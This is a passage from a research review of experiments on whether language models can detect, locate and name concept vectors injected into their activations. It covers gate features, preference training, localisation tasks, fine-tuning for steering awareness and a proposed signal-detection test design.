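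All three predictions failed. The most telling result is how Qwen judged the other model. Without steering, it thought "Blood." was a sign of an injection 58 percent of the time. With steering toward the same word, this fell to as low as 34 percent, presumably because the word now seemed more normal. So Qwen does appear to judge by how improbable the text looks when the question is about another model. When the question was about itself, the matching word had the opposite effect. (Llama's judgements of the other model did not fall in this way.)

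The problem with prompt length doesn't undermine this argument much, because only the second prediction compares prompts of different lengths. The first and third compare versions of the same short prompt, and Qwen's fall from 58 to 34 percent is between steered and unsteered runs of the same long prompt.

However, the odd word may have had an effect even though the model made no reports about itself. A model with a firm default of "no" could become much less certain and still answer "no" every time. If steering then moved it closer to "yes", the odd word could be enough to change its answer, which would also explain why reports became more frequent. Stranger text does produce false reports in some models, as the obsession prompts in *Can LLMs Introspect?* did. I think the improbable-prompt explanation doesn't fully account for detection, but a model may well use oddness in the text as part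 of its evidence.

Prefill experiments also give it little support. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's judgment of whether someone else had written its answer did not depend on the internal directions that track surprise. A more direct test for injections would calculate S under each concept vector and check whether the model detects the vectors that raise S most.

### Features that hold back a "yes"

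If models respond to the altered activations, some internal mechanism should produce that response. Lindsey suggested one that fires when activations depart from their expected values. Those values depend on the prompt, so the mechanism couldn't compare every activation with one fixed baseline. Lindsey also thought it might cover only some directions, because models detect some concepts much better than others. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors rarely trigger detection, which supports this. The name "anomaly detection" is therefore slightly misleading if it suggests that any disturbance would trigger the mechanism.

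Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. They added vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and ran 100 trials for each. The model reported an injection in 38 percent of trials on average, but it did so in at least 90 percent of trials for 55 concepts and in none for 63. It often detected vivid words such as "garlic", "thunderstorms" and "scorpions", but never "irony", "karma" or "silk". With the "garlic" vector, it wrote "I can practically smell it!" With "mirrors", it denied any injection and then wrote about the limits of self-perception.

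Macar and colleagues used transcoders to see which parts of the model mattered. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate one of the model's MLPs using a very large number of features, each ideally representing one thing. The researchers selected the 200 features that most promoted the answer "No" and called them gates. Many gates are most active when nothing is injected and become less active as steering gets stronger in either direction. In ordinary text, the most important gate responds to words that come before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "oh no".

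Other features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, become more active as steering gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms when the vector stands for "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

Macar and colleagues tested both groups by exchanging their activity between runs with and without an injection:

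| Change | Reports of an injection |
|---|---|
| Injection present, gates reset to their values without one | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| No injection, gates given their values from a steered run | Rose to as much as 25.1% |
| Injection present, 441,000 evidence carriers reset | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| No injection, carriers given their values from a steered run | Rose to about 10.5% |

A set of at most 200 gates had a larger effect than 441,000 carriers. The 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect. Detection in Gemma seems to work by preventing a "no" that the model would otherwise give.

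Resetting the gates affected naming much less than detection. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. The model named the concept correctly 57.7 percent of the time normally and 46.2 percent with the gates reset. This fits the split between detection and naming in Qwen and Llama. Gemma detected injections best when they were made in the middle layers, but its naming improved as they were made closer to the last layers, where the vector can more easily push the concept word directly into the output.

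#### How the carriers suppress the gates

A simplified gate works like this:

g = max(0, b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − …)

The gate has a normal activity b, and each active carrier e reduces it by an amount that depends on its weight w. Suppose one carrier responds to a vector and another to its opposite, with equal weights. If s is the steering strength, negative for the opposite vector, the formula becomes

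g = max(0, b − w|s|)

The gate is then most active when s is zero and becomes less active as s moves away from zero in either direction. Through this mechanism, many carriers, each covering a different direction, could produce one signal for a wide range of disturbances. The mechanism also explains how Gemma can sometimes detect both a vector and its opposite.

The researchers confirmed the link by resetting the carriers during steering. For six example concepts, this roughly doubled the main gate's activity, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. The six included "trees", which Gemma detected 97 percent of the time, and "monuments", which it never detected. The same chain seems to operate for both, but "monuments" doesn't suppress the gate enough to change the answer.

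Lederman and Mahowald found signs of a similar suppressed signal in Qwen. Steering multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by up to a trillion in logit lens readings of the model's intermediate layers, even on trials where the model then denied an injection. On unrelated factual questions, steering mostly favoured "no" instead.

The circuit is less certain than the causal tests may suggest, because transcoders only approximate the model. One test that didn't use them replaced the whole MLP output at layer 45, where the main gate is, with its average from unsteered runs, and detection fell from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. Findings on the role of attention also differ. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma-3-27B, while Zou and colleagues found groups of 32 heads that could raise or suppress reports in three smaller models. These findings needn't conflict,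 since Zou and colleagues selected their heads as a group and used a task in which the model had to locate the change. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also describes heads in fine-tuned models that, like the gates, respond to injections in both directions.

It isn't clear that the gates are specific to injected thoughts. Features that respond before "no" in ordinary text could also suppress "yes" on other questions, and a general weakening of firm answers might look much like gate suppression. Recording the same gates while a steered Gemma answers factual questions would help settle this.

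### What post-training adds

The main gate responds much less to steering in Gemma's base version, which has had no chat training and can't tell injection trials from others. Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which stage of post-training makes the difference, because its developers have published the model after each stage.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies. In OLMo, direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes next. It uses pairs of replies to the same request and trains the model to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers took OLMo after supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in several ways. The score below is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points:

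| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the better replies | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the better reply chosen at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse replies swapped | −21.8 |

A negative score means that the model claimed an injection more often without a vector than with one. Only training on the real preferences produced useful detection; training the model to imitate the same good replies did not. The subject of the replies mattered little. Training on pairs about mathematics alone gave a score of +7.8, and pairs about code alone +8.3, although neither subject is obviously related to introspection.

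Much of the improvement comes from the model no longer claiming injections that didn't happen. DPO is the first stage at which OLMo's false positives fall to about zero. This suggests that preference training teaches the model to reliably answer "no" by default, which an injection can then override. The researchers don't know how it does this. DPO alone can't fully explain Gemma's improvement, because their own DPO training of the base model reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the version Google released.

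Post-training can also make models too ready to deny that anything is wrong. Macar and colleagues trained five open models to prefer replies acknowledging that something in the model plays a role like that of a feeling over replies flatly denying it. At a strength of 2, all five then detected injections better, with false positives still near zero. Training them to sound emotional mainly produced false reports. Weakening a model's general tendency to refuse requests also raised detection.

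### A trained vector that improves detection

Gemma seems able to detect many more injections than it normally reports. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they call a bias vector and keep on all the time, to make the model report injections correctly. The training examples covered 400 concepts, with and without injections, and the target was a short sentence that named the injected word or denied an injection.

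On 100 concepts not used in training, the best version of the vector, added at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false positives. The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't contain information about which concept was injected, and the model must already have had most of what it needed. With the vector on, the main gate was suppressed and later layers contributed more to the answer.

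The bias vector made Gemma much better at detecting injections but worse at reporting other facts about its context. In a separate test, Gemma had to classify an earlier reply as its own or as inserted by someone else. The vector lowered the share of inserted replies it identified correctly from 36.3 to 16.1 percent. It also made Gemma less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to exam questions. Gemma's replies became about half as long in these tests, and Macar and colleagues think the training on short, confident statements gave it an assertive style.

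### What the detector could tell a model about its input

The gates combine evidence from very many features into something close to a single yes or no. In Gemma, a "yes" under the standard prompt is strong evidence of an injection, because false positives are so rare. A "no" is much weaker evidence against one. If half of the trials have an injection and the model detects 38 percent of the injections, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 38 percent. For "silk" or "irony", a "no" doesn't change the probability at all.

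A model's report that nothing is unusual is therefore poor evidence that its record of the text is intact. A report that something is unusual doesn't show that the record is damaged either, since a steered model can often still copy a sentence correctly. Such a report also can't show which word the model has misread or what the right word was. The model has to get this from the stored prompt, which the steering may have altered.

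The detector also seems to depend on the model being told what to look for. When Macar and colleagues left out the explanation of injections and asked Gemma and Qwen3-235B only whether they noticed anything unusual, both models detected fewer injections and gave more false reports. This more general question is closer to what someone would ask about a suspicious text.

There is also no evidence that noticing something is wrong keeps a model from misdescribing its input. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added vectors for absent objects to the image tokens of 108 photographs, and the model mentioned the object in 87 percent of its captions. Its answers to yes-or-no questions about whether the object was there changed much less. So a model may be able to reject a false detail when asked about it directly and still include it in a free description.

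The answer "apple" suggests how a false complaint about a text could arise. When asked to name a concept, a model that detects a disturbance but not its content guesses a common one. If asked what was wrong with its prompt, the same model might respond to the real disturbance by guessing a common fault, such as repeated or garbled text. No one seems to have tested this. If it is right, the same few faults should turn up whatever vector the researcher injects, just as "apple" does.

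## Locating the altered sentence, and training models to report steering

A model that detects a disturbance but can't name it may still be able to locate it. In a report about an input, the location may be more useful than the name, because the reader then knows which part of the text to distrust. Since December 2025, researchers have tested this ability by asking models which sentence in a list was steered, or which of two was steered more strongly. Some have also trained models to report steering, with large gains.

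### Ten numbered sentences

Godet, who had raised the yes-bias objection, proposed testing whether a model can identify the altered sentence in *Introspection via localization* (2025), and *Detecting the Disturbance* ran a larger version of the test on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt lists ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers add a concept vector to every token of one sentence and ask where the injected thought is. They write the start of the model's reply: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The model's answer is the number from 1 to 10 with the highest logit, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

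They steer each of the ten sentences in turn and keep the list the same. Suppose steering makes the model favour "yes", or favour the number 3, regardless of which sentence has the vector. The model then gives the same answer all ten times and is right once. Adding the same amount c to the logit Lⱼ of every number j doesn't help either, since

argmax (Lⱼ + c) = argmax Lⱼ

A model can beat 10 percent only if the position of the vector affects its answer.

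Because the "Yes" is preset, however, the test doesn't require the model to judge whether anything was altered, and the model can't answer "nowhere". Llama-3.1-8B can therefore do well here even though its yes-or-no answers are no evidence of detection.

Llama chose the right sentence 88 percent of the time at its best setting, with the vector at layer 2 of 32 and a strength of 5. It scored 76 percent at layer 3 with the same strength, and 65 percent at layer 4 with a strength of 8. From layer 11 upward it scored at or below chance, even with strengths up to 20. Godet's original version used five sentences, so chance was 20 percent. Gemma-3-27B reached 98 percent in that version, at layer 18 of 62. The exact figure means little because it represents 49 of 50 predictions at the best layer tested, but it is too high to be due to luck.

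### Which of two injections is stronger

In the second task, the researchers add the same vector to two sentences at different strengths and ask the model which sentence has the stronger injected thought. Then they swap the strengths, so a model that always picks the first sentence scores 50 percent. They test four pairs of strengths at 15 layers.

Llama scored 83 percent at layer 3 when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73 percent when they were 2 and 6. Its accuracy averaged 47 percent across layers 15 to 30. *Detecting the Disturbance* interprets the results as graded sensitivity, because accuracy was higher for 3 and 7 than for 3 and 5. But 2 and 6 are as far apart as 3 and 7, and the accuracies differ by ten percentage points, so the gap between strengths can't be the only thing that affects accuracy.

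The 83 percent is how often the injection moved the model's preference between "1" and "2" in the right direction, compared with its preference without steering. A model with a strong bias toward "1" could therefore score well while still answering "1" whichever sentence was altered. The ten-sentence task doesn't subtract a baseline, so its 88 percent is how often the model's top answer was correct.

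### Why early layers work best

To see how the location reaches the answer, the researchers added a vector at layer 2 to one sentence in a list of five. They then measured how much each head's attention from the last token to each sentence changed. In layer 3, all 32 heads showed their largest increase at the steered sentence on every trial. In layers 20 to 31, the heads did so 37 percent of the time on average, where chance would be 20 percent. The answer took more layers to form. In logit lens readings, the right number ranked first in 28 percent of trials at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20.

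When a vector is added at layer 20, the model therefore has few layers left to turn a location into a number. Later layers also gradually shrink the disturbance. Another possible explanation is that activation vectors usually get longer with depth, so a strength of 5 is a weaker disturbance at layer 20 than at layer 2.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) scaled the vector to the typical length of the activations at each layer. They used nine sentences, so chance was 11.1 percent. With a vector four times the typical length, the base version of OLMo-3-32B identified the right sentence 89.6 percent of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, and 37.7 percent of the time when they added it at layer 6 of 64. The advantage of the earliest layers therefore doesn't come only from differences in the vector's relative length, although vectors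 of equal relative length may still disrupt the model by different amounts.

Even a base model can do this. Macar and colleagues found that, in a closely related OLMo model, useful yes-or-no detection appeared only with preference training. Locating a vector when told that there is one seems to be a more basic ability than deciding whether there is one.

### How a steered sentence can stand out

Godet argues that a model can't fake high accuracy on this test. The design does rule out a bias toward answering yes, but a model could still find the altered sentence without monitoring its own state in any interesting sense.

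Rubin and colleagues found that the vector behind Llama's 88 percent was about twice as long as a typical activation at that layer. In the earlier cosine example, adding a vector of that relative length raised the similarity of two unrelated tokens from 0 to 0.8. The list would then contain one sentence whose tokens look much alike and nine ordinary sentences. Any head that attends to whatever differs from its surroundings would pick out the altered sentence, regardless of the question. Every head in layer 3 did so, which fits this explanation better than it fits a specialised monitor. *Detecting the Disturbance* also concludes that the model uses general-purpose mechanisms, though it still calls the result partial introspection.

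How little is needed to carry the location becomes clear in networks that have learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple external classifier, to read the steered sentence from the activation at the position where OLMo would answer. The model's answers and the probe's then developed very differently:

| OLMo-3-32B, vector at layer 0 | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
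| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before OLMo had any training, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. In separate random networks, with no question in the prompt, a probe could identify the location more often than chance from a token 256 tokens after the list, so the architecture alone spreads a trace of the injection to later tokens. During training, OLMo learns to turn such a trace into an answer, though a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the same trace.

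#### Asking a different question

If the vector simply marks a sentence as the answer, the model should pick that sentence whatever the question. Godet replaced the question with "Which sentence do you prefer?" and accuracy fell to chance, so the wording matters. But a commenter on *Introspection via localization* ran other controls on Qwen2.5-14B, and the model picked the steered sentence at least as often when asked which sentence was abstract as when asked about injected thoughts.

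The vectors in that experiment were differences such as "animal" minus "dog", so they may well have pointed toward abstractness. Godet takes the result as further support, since an injected thought might well seem abstract. But the result supports representational distortion equally well. A model that calls "The dog barks loudly" abstract is making a false report about its input, and if it reads only that sentence as strangely abstract, it can easily guess where the injection was.

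#### Random vectors and the option to answer "none"

The ten-position test of Zou and colleagues is stricter, because the model can also answer "none". They tested several sets of labels for the ten tokens, some in shuffled order. On average, Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 66 percent of steered trials, Qwen3-4B in 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 44 percent. On trials without a vector, the models correctly answered "none" 88, 89 and 63 percent of the time, respectively. Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts because the models located them well on other prompts, so these figures don't describe a typical concept.

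Random vectors of the same relative length almost never worked. Accuracy was 0.8 percent in Qwen, 6.7 percent in Llama and zero in Gemma. The models also did not locate a token when the researchers replaced it with a different word instead of adding a vector. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what the vector represents and not just to the size of the disturbance.

A random vector can leave a usable trace of its location without the model reporting that anything happened. The models mostly answered "none" to random vectors, which doesn't show whether they could have located them. When Llama did name a position, it was right about 27 percent of the time (6.7 out of 24.9), and Qwen was right about 25 percent of the time, whereas an answer unrelated to the injection would be right 10 percent of the time. When Rubin and colleagues forced OLMo to choose, it located random vectors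 at layer 6 in 32.6 percent of trials, not far below the 42.8 percent for concept vectors.

### Teaching small models to find the sentence

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* examines whether training can improve these answers. It first tests untrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and untrained Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. In a five-sentence version, where chance is 20 percent, the smallest Llama did no better than chance, even at its best layer and strength, while the 3B and 8B models reached about 65 and 88 percent. When comparing steering strengths for abstract concepts, the Gemma models reached about 85, 90 and 95 percent.

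The researchers then fine-tuned the three Llama models on the ten-sentence task. For each example they drew ten sentences, steered one of them, i, and adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce

loss = −log p(i | prompt)

The loss is low when the model gives the right number a high probability. One version of the training always added the vector at layer 3. Another chose among layers 0 to 15 at random. The table gives accuracy on 50 new concepts, averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, with chance at 10 percent:

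| Model | Before training | Trained at layer 3 | Trained at random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 28.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 22.7% | 28.3% |

The averages are low partly because they include layers and strengths at which hardly any model succeeds. At their best settings in this evaluation, the two larger models already scored 100 percent before training. The smallest model ends up far ahead, but training used only layers 0 to 15, which are all of its layers and only half of the 8B model's. The larger models were therefore tested on some layers that were not used in training, so the table is weak evidence about which size learns best.

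Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the 1B model's score only to 14.9 percent and didn't help the two larger models when the layer varied. If the training had taught the models to detect any disturbance, random vectors should have worked better.

The paper also reports that the skill carries over to strength comparison, on which the models had no training. When the training also required the 1B model to name the concept, its average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Before training, it picked the weaker injection more often than not. Accuracy in the best single setting rose from 49.9 to 100 percent, so something carried over, but only under some conditions. The 3B and 8B models still averaged below 50 percent after the same training.

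### Training models to say what was injected

Locating a vector from a list is still a narrow task. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to answer Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. They used 500 concepts from 21 categories, including animals, emotions, professions and words in other languages. They computed a vector for each concept using Lindsey's method and added it at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way up the model.

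The training data also contained cases meant to prevent shortcuts. In some, the prompt named a different concept from the injected one. In others, the model received either no vector or random noise with the same magnitude as a concept vector, and the correct answer was that nothing had been injected. Half of the training data was ordinary instruction-following, to preserve the models' other abilities.

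The test used 121 new concepts, at four strengths. These are the rates in the latest version of the paper, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after | Named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | 0% |
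| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 0% |

The protocol has 125 control trials, so zero false positives is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 percent. When the researchers varied which prompt token received the vector in Gemma, the false positive rate was between 4 and 6 percent, so the zero rates depend somewhat on the set-up.

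Naming improved even more than detection. Untrained Qwen3-235B named the right concept in at most about a quarter of the cases it detected in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, while trained Gemma did so in 86 percent. Gemma still named 71 percent of concepts when the vector was on the first token of the prompt, so the vector wasn't simply pushing the concept word into the next token. But the context could interfere. When it was about cats and the vector stood for "dog", Gemma sometimes reported no anomalies. It answered correctly in 70 percent of all trials where the context favoured another concept.

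### A monitor or a learned signature

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why such training should work with a standard result from statistics. Suppose activations normally vary around a mean μ with covariance Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. If a known vector v may have been added, the best test of an activation h′ is to compute

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and report an injection when s is large. This measures how far the activation has moved in the direction of v, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The signal-to-noise ratio is α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so detection should rise steeply once the strength α passes some threshold. In Gemma it rose from zero at a strength of 0.5 to 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2.

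A general alarm would instead measure the size of the deviation in any direction, for example (h′ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ), and would react to random vectors too. To find out which kind of detector Gemma had learned, the researchers computed vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them to the same length:

| How they computed the vector | Cosine with the training type | Detected |
|---|---|---|
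| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Weights of a logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection closely follows similarity to the training vectors. The model handles new concepts, so it has learned more than a list of 500 separate patterns, but the vectors it recognises still belong to one family. The researchers made each of these vectors by subtracting the same average over 152 everyday words. The vectors may therefore share a component unrelated to any one concept, which a model could learn to detect.

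The model had been trained to answer "no" to noise, so the result for random directions shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the model would ignore noise without it. The low detection rates for principal components are also ambiguous, because missing a vector is a smaller failure if that vector doesn't make the model think or talk about the concept. The researchers would need to compare how often the model detects each vector with how strongly that vector steers it.

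Inside the trained Gemma, the disturbances from different concepts turn toward a common direction between the injection and the last layer, and their average cosine with that direction rises from about 0.2 to 0.75. The researchers fitted a linear map with a constant offset that predicts the final disturbance from the original vector. Adding the predicted disturbance directly to the last layer gave the same probability of a detection report as ordinary steering, but adding the original vector there did not. For "anger", the predicted disturbance strongly favours "Yes" over "No". The untrained model transforms vectors in a similar way but toward a different direction, so training seems to have connected an existing process to a new answer.

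A detector built this way is useful, but it doesn't yet monitor the model's own states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* describes a stronger test, in which researchers trained models to report low-level quantities, such as how active one neuron was at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during the run, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually go with it.

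Training on replaced values as well as natural ones largely fixed this. The researchers accept a report as faithful only if it is accurate for both kinds of value, because a model that succeeds only with replaced values may be detecting an anomaly without being able to read its normal state. The tests in Introspection Fine-Tuning and Steering Awareness cover only half of that standard, because researchers had inserted every state that the models had to report. Even the models trained on both kinds of value did not generalise to neurons or layers outside their training, which is another reason to expect a learned detector to be narrow.

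### Whether training helps a model read its input

Neither Introspection Fine-Tuning nor Steering Awareness tested whether a trained model could copy or describe its input while being steered. A model might learn to locate the altered sentence very accurately and still be unable to report what that sentence contained.

The closest evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who asked five of their models 150 factual questions while steering them toward a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after being trained to detect steering. The rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent in Gemma and from 21.2 to 34.8 percent in Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the increase is an artefact, because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, and an incoherent reply doesn't count as the targeted answer. Still, being able to detect steering evidently didn't protect the trained models'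 answers from it.

The training, like the bias vector of Macar and colleagues, can damage other abilities, including ones that reading depends on. Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9 to 51.1 percent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Applying the learned change at nine tenths of full size kept detection intact but brought the mathematics score back only to 33.2 percent. The Qwen models' scores fell less, and Introspection Fine-Tuning lowered its models' scores on similar tests by only a few points.

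Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance would need its own training objective, in which the model learns to give the right answer despite the vector. For input reports, the equivalent would be to train a model both to repeat a steered sentence correctly and to say that someone had steered it. It is an open question whether one model can learn both skills without one interfering with the other.

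## How to test a steered model's report about its input

No published experiment seems to have asked one steered model to copy a text, describe the text's condition and say what someone altered. Researchers have studied these abilities separately, with different models and vectors, so it is hard to tell whether a model that passes one test would fail another. A single experiment could test all three abilities if it also included texts that someone really had damaged. It would need only a model with public weights, such as Gemma-3-27B.

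### Crossing the text with the activations

The test uses short passages of two or three sentences. The researcher leaves the passage intact in half of the trials and, in the other half, scrambles some of its words, repeats one of its sentences or inserts a sentence on an unrelated topic. Independently of this, the researcher either leaves the model's activations unchanged or adds a concept vector to them at every token of the passage. If the inserted sentence is about bread, the vector should also represent bread, so that both changes push toward the same topic. The obsession prompts in the three-choice test had the weakness of ordering the model to bring up the concept, which an inserted sentence does not do.

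The prompt first explains that someone may have altered the text, the model's internals, both or neither. The passage follows, and then one of three requests:

1. Copy the passage exactly, including any errors.
2. Choose the best description of the passage: ordinary, garbled, repetitive or containing an off-topic sentence.
3. Choose what was altered: nothing, the text, the internals or both.

The researcher makes each request in a separate run so that the answer to one doesn't become context for the next. Because the request comes after the passage, the researcher can process the prompt up to that point once and reuse the stored result for all three requests. The model then answers from the same stored result each time, which Lindsey's copying test could not guarantee.

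| Text | Activations | Correct answer to the third request | What the cell checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Normal | Nothing | How often the model reports changes that did not happen |
| Altered | Normal | The text | Whether it recognises real damage, and whether it blames its internals for it |
| Intact | Steered | The internals | Whether steering makes an undamaged text seem damaged |
| Altered | Steered | Both | Whether it reports steering when the text already explains the oddness |

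The third cell matters most for input reports. Suppose the model calls an intact passage repetitive. If it copies the passage correctly, it can still read the wording and only its description is wrong. If its copy contains a sentence twice, the error affects copying as well. We can interpret either result only if the model usually recognises a sentence that really is doubled, which the second cell tests. That cell also shows whether the model corrects errors without saying so when it copies. If it does, it might also correct damage from steering, which would make its correct copies weaker evidence that the record is intact.

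The fourth cell tests whether the model answers by elimination. A model that names its internals as the cause only when it finds nothing wrong with the passage will answer "the text" here and fail to report the steering.

The word-replacement control of Zou and colleagues nearly matches the second cell. Their models named the changed position in only 1 to 11 percent of trials, but the models had no way to answer that the text had changed, so the result doesn't show whether they noticed the change.

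### Where to steer and how to score

The vector should be present only while the model reads the passage, so that it doesn't directly influence the answer. Even then, its effect reaches tokens after the passage. In Zou and colleagues' models, the heads that select a position attend to the token just after the injected one, which already carries a trace of the injection. To restore a clean record before the question, a researcher must therefore replace the stored entries for both the passage and the tokens that follow it.

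Some of the steered trials should use random vectors of the same size, to check whether complaints about the text depend on what the vector stands for. The simplest way to match them is to scale every vector to the activation it changes:

h′ = h + α‖h‖u

Here u has length 1 and points in either the concept's direction or a random direction. Zou and colleagues used this scaling, and their models named a position about as often with a random vector as with no vector.

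For the two multiple-choice requests, the researcher should label the options with letters and record the probability of each letter as the first token of the answer. At that point the model has not written anything that could give it clues, and no judge has to interpret a free-form reply. Probabilities also reveal shifts too small to change the chosen answer, as they did in the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. For the copying request, the researcher has to score the whole reply.

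The labels can greatly affect the result. With nothing injected, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 97 percent of prompts when the positions were labeled A to J in order, but on only 13 percent when they were labeled with shuffled digits. So the researcher should vary which letter stands for which answer, in the same way in all four cells.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of trial apart from the willingness to say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

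d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of steered trials on which the model reports steering, and F is the same share for unsteered trials. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when the model reports steering equally often on both kinds of trial. The criterion, c, is positive when the model tends not to report steering.

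Suppose a model reports altered internals on 40 of 100 steered trials and on 5 of 100 normal ones. Then z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.39 and c is about 0.95. The model has some ability to detect steering but is biased toward not reporting it.

Three invented models could all produce this result and still differ in the other two cells. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each one says its internals were altered, counting both "the internals" and "both":

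| Text and activations | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, normal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Intact, steered | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Altered, normal | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Altered, steered | 40 | 10 | 38 |
| d′ for steering, intact text | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| d′ for source (second row against third) | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| d′ for steering, altered text | 0 | 0.12 | 1.10 |

Model A attributes the problem to its internals equally often when it is steered and when the text is really damaged, so its sensitivity to the source is zero. Model B seems to identify the source, but not when it is steered and the text is also damaged, which suggests that it infers steering by elimination. Only model C reports steering about equally well with intact and damaged text. But its 8 percent in the third row might only mean that it rarely notices damaged text. Its answers to the second request would show whether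 that is the case.

With 100 trials per cell, the standard error of the 1.39 is about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.9 to 1.9. Model A's estimate is zero, but its true value could be as high as about 0.35. These ranges assume independent trials. If the same passages appear many times, the researcher should estimate the error by resampling whole passages, much as *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI writing, does with groups of related texts.

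That study also uses two checks that would work well here. It changes the order of the answers and tells the model that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts are of the kind it is looking for. Both changes should move c and leave d′ alone. If d′ moves too, the formulas don't describe the model's answers well. The study also calculates d′ from probabilities, with no cut-off between yes and no:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

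AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen steered trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A d′ of 1.39 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.84.

When a model never gives a false positive, its sensitivity, d′, can't be calculated from the raw rates because z(0) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to each count and one trial to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for people guessing whether a teammate is an AI. With 40 detections in 100 trials and no false positives in another 100, this gives a d′ of 2.33. A single false positive would lower it to 1.92, so a sensitivity based on zero false positives is quite uncertain.

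### Causal bypassing

A high d′ doesn't show how the injection led to the answer. In an introspective report, the injection changes an internal state, and that state then produces the report. But the injection could also produce an accurate report by a separate route, so that the report doesn't depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

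In one of their examples, which involves no steering, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model then lost its preference for risk, it would still call itself risk-seeking. Another example is a "bread" vector that simply makes the model talk about bread.

Morris and Plunkett know of only one general way to avoid the problem, which is to find an intervention that changes the state and could plausibly lead to a correct report only through that state. Naming the concept does not meet this condition, but they argued that Lindsey's yes-or-no question does, because a bread vector has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection.

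A commenter called Derek then suggested a way Morris and Plunkett had missed that bypassing could occur even with a yes-or-no question. Imagine a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright can win by having the patient say yes and describe an aardvark. A steered model might likewise say "yes" because this lets it bring up the concept later in the reply. Morris and Plunkett added a note to the post acknowledging this possibility.

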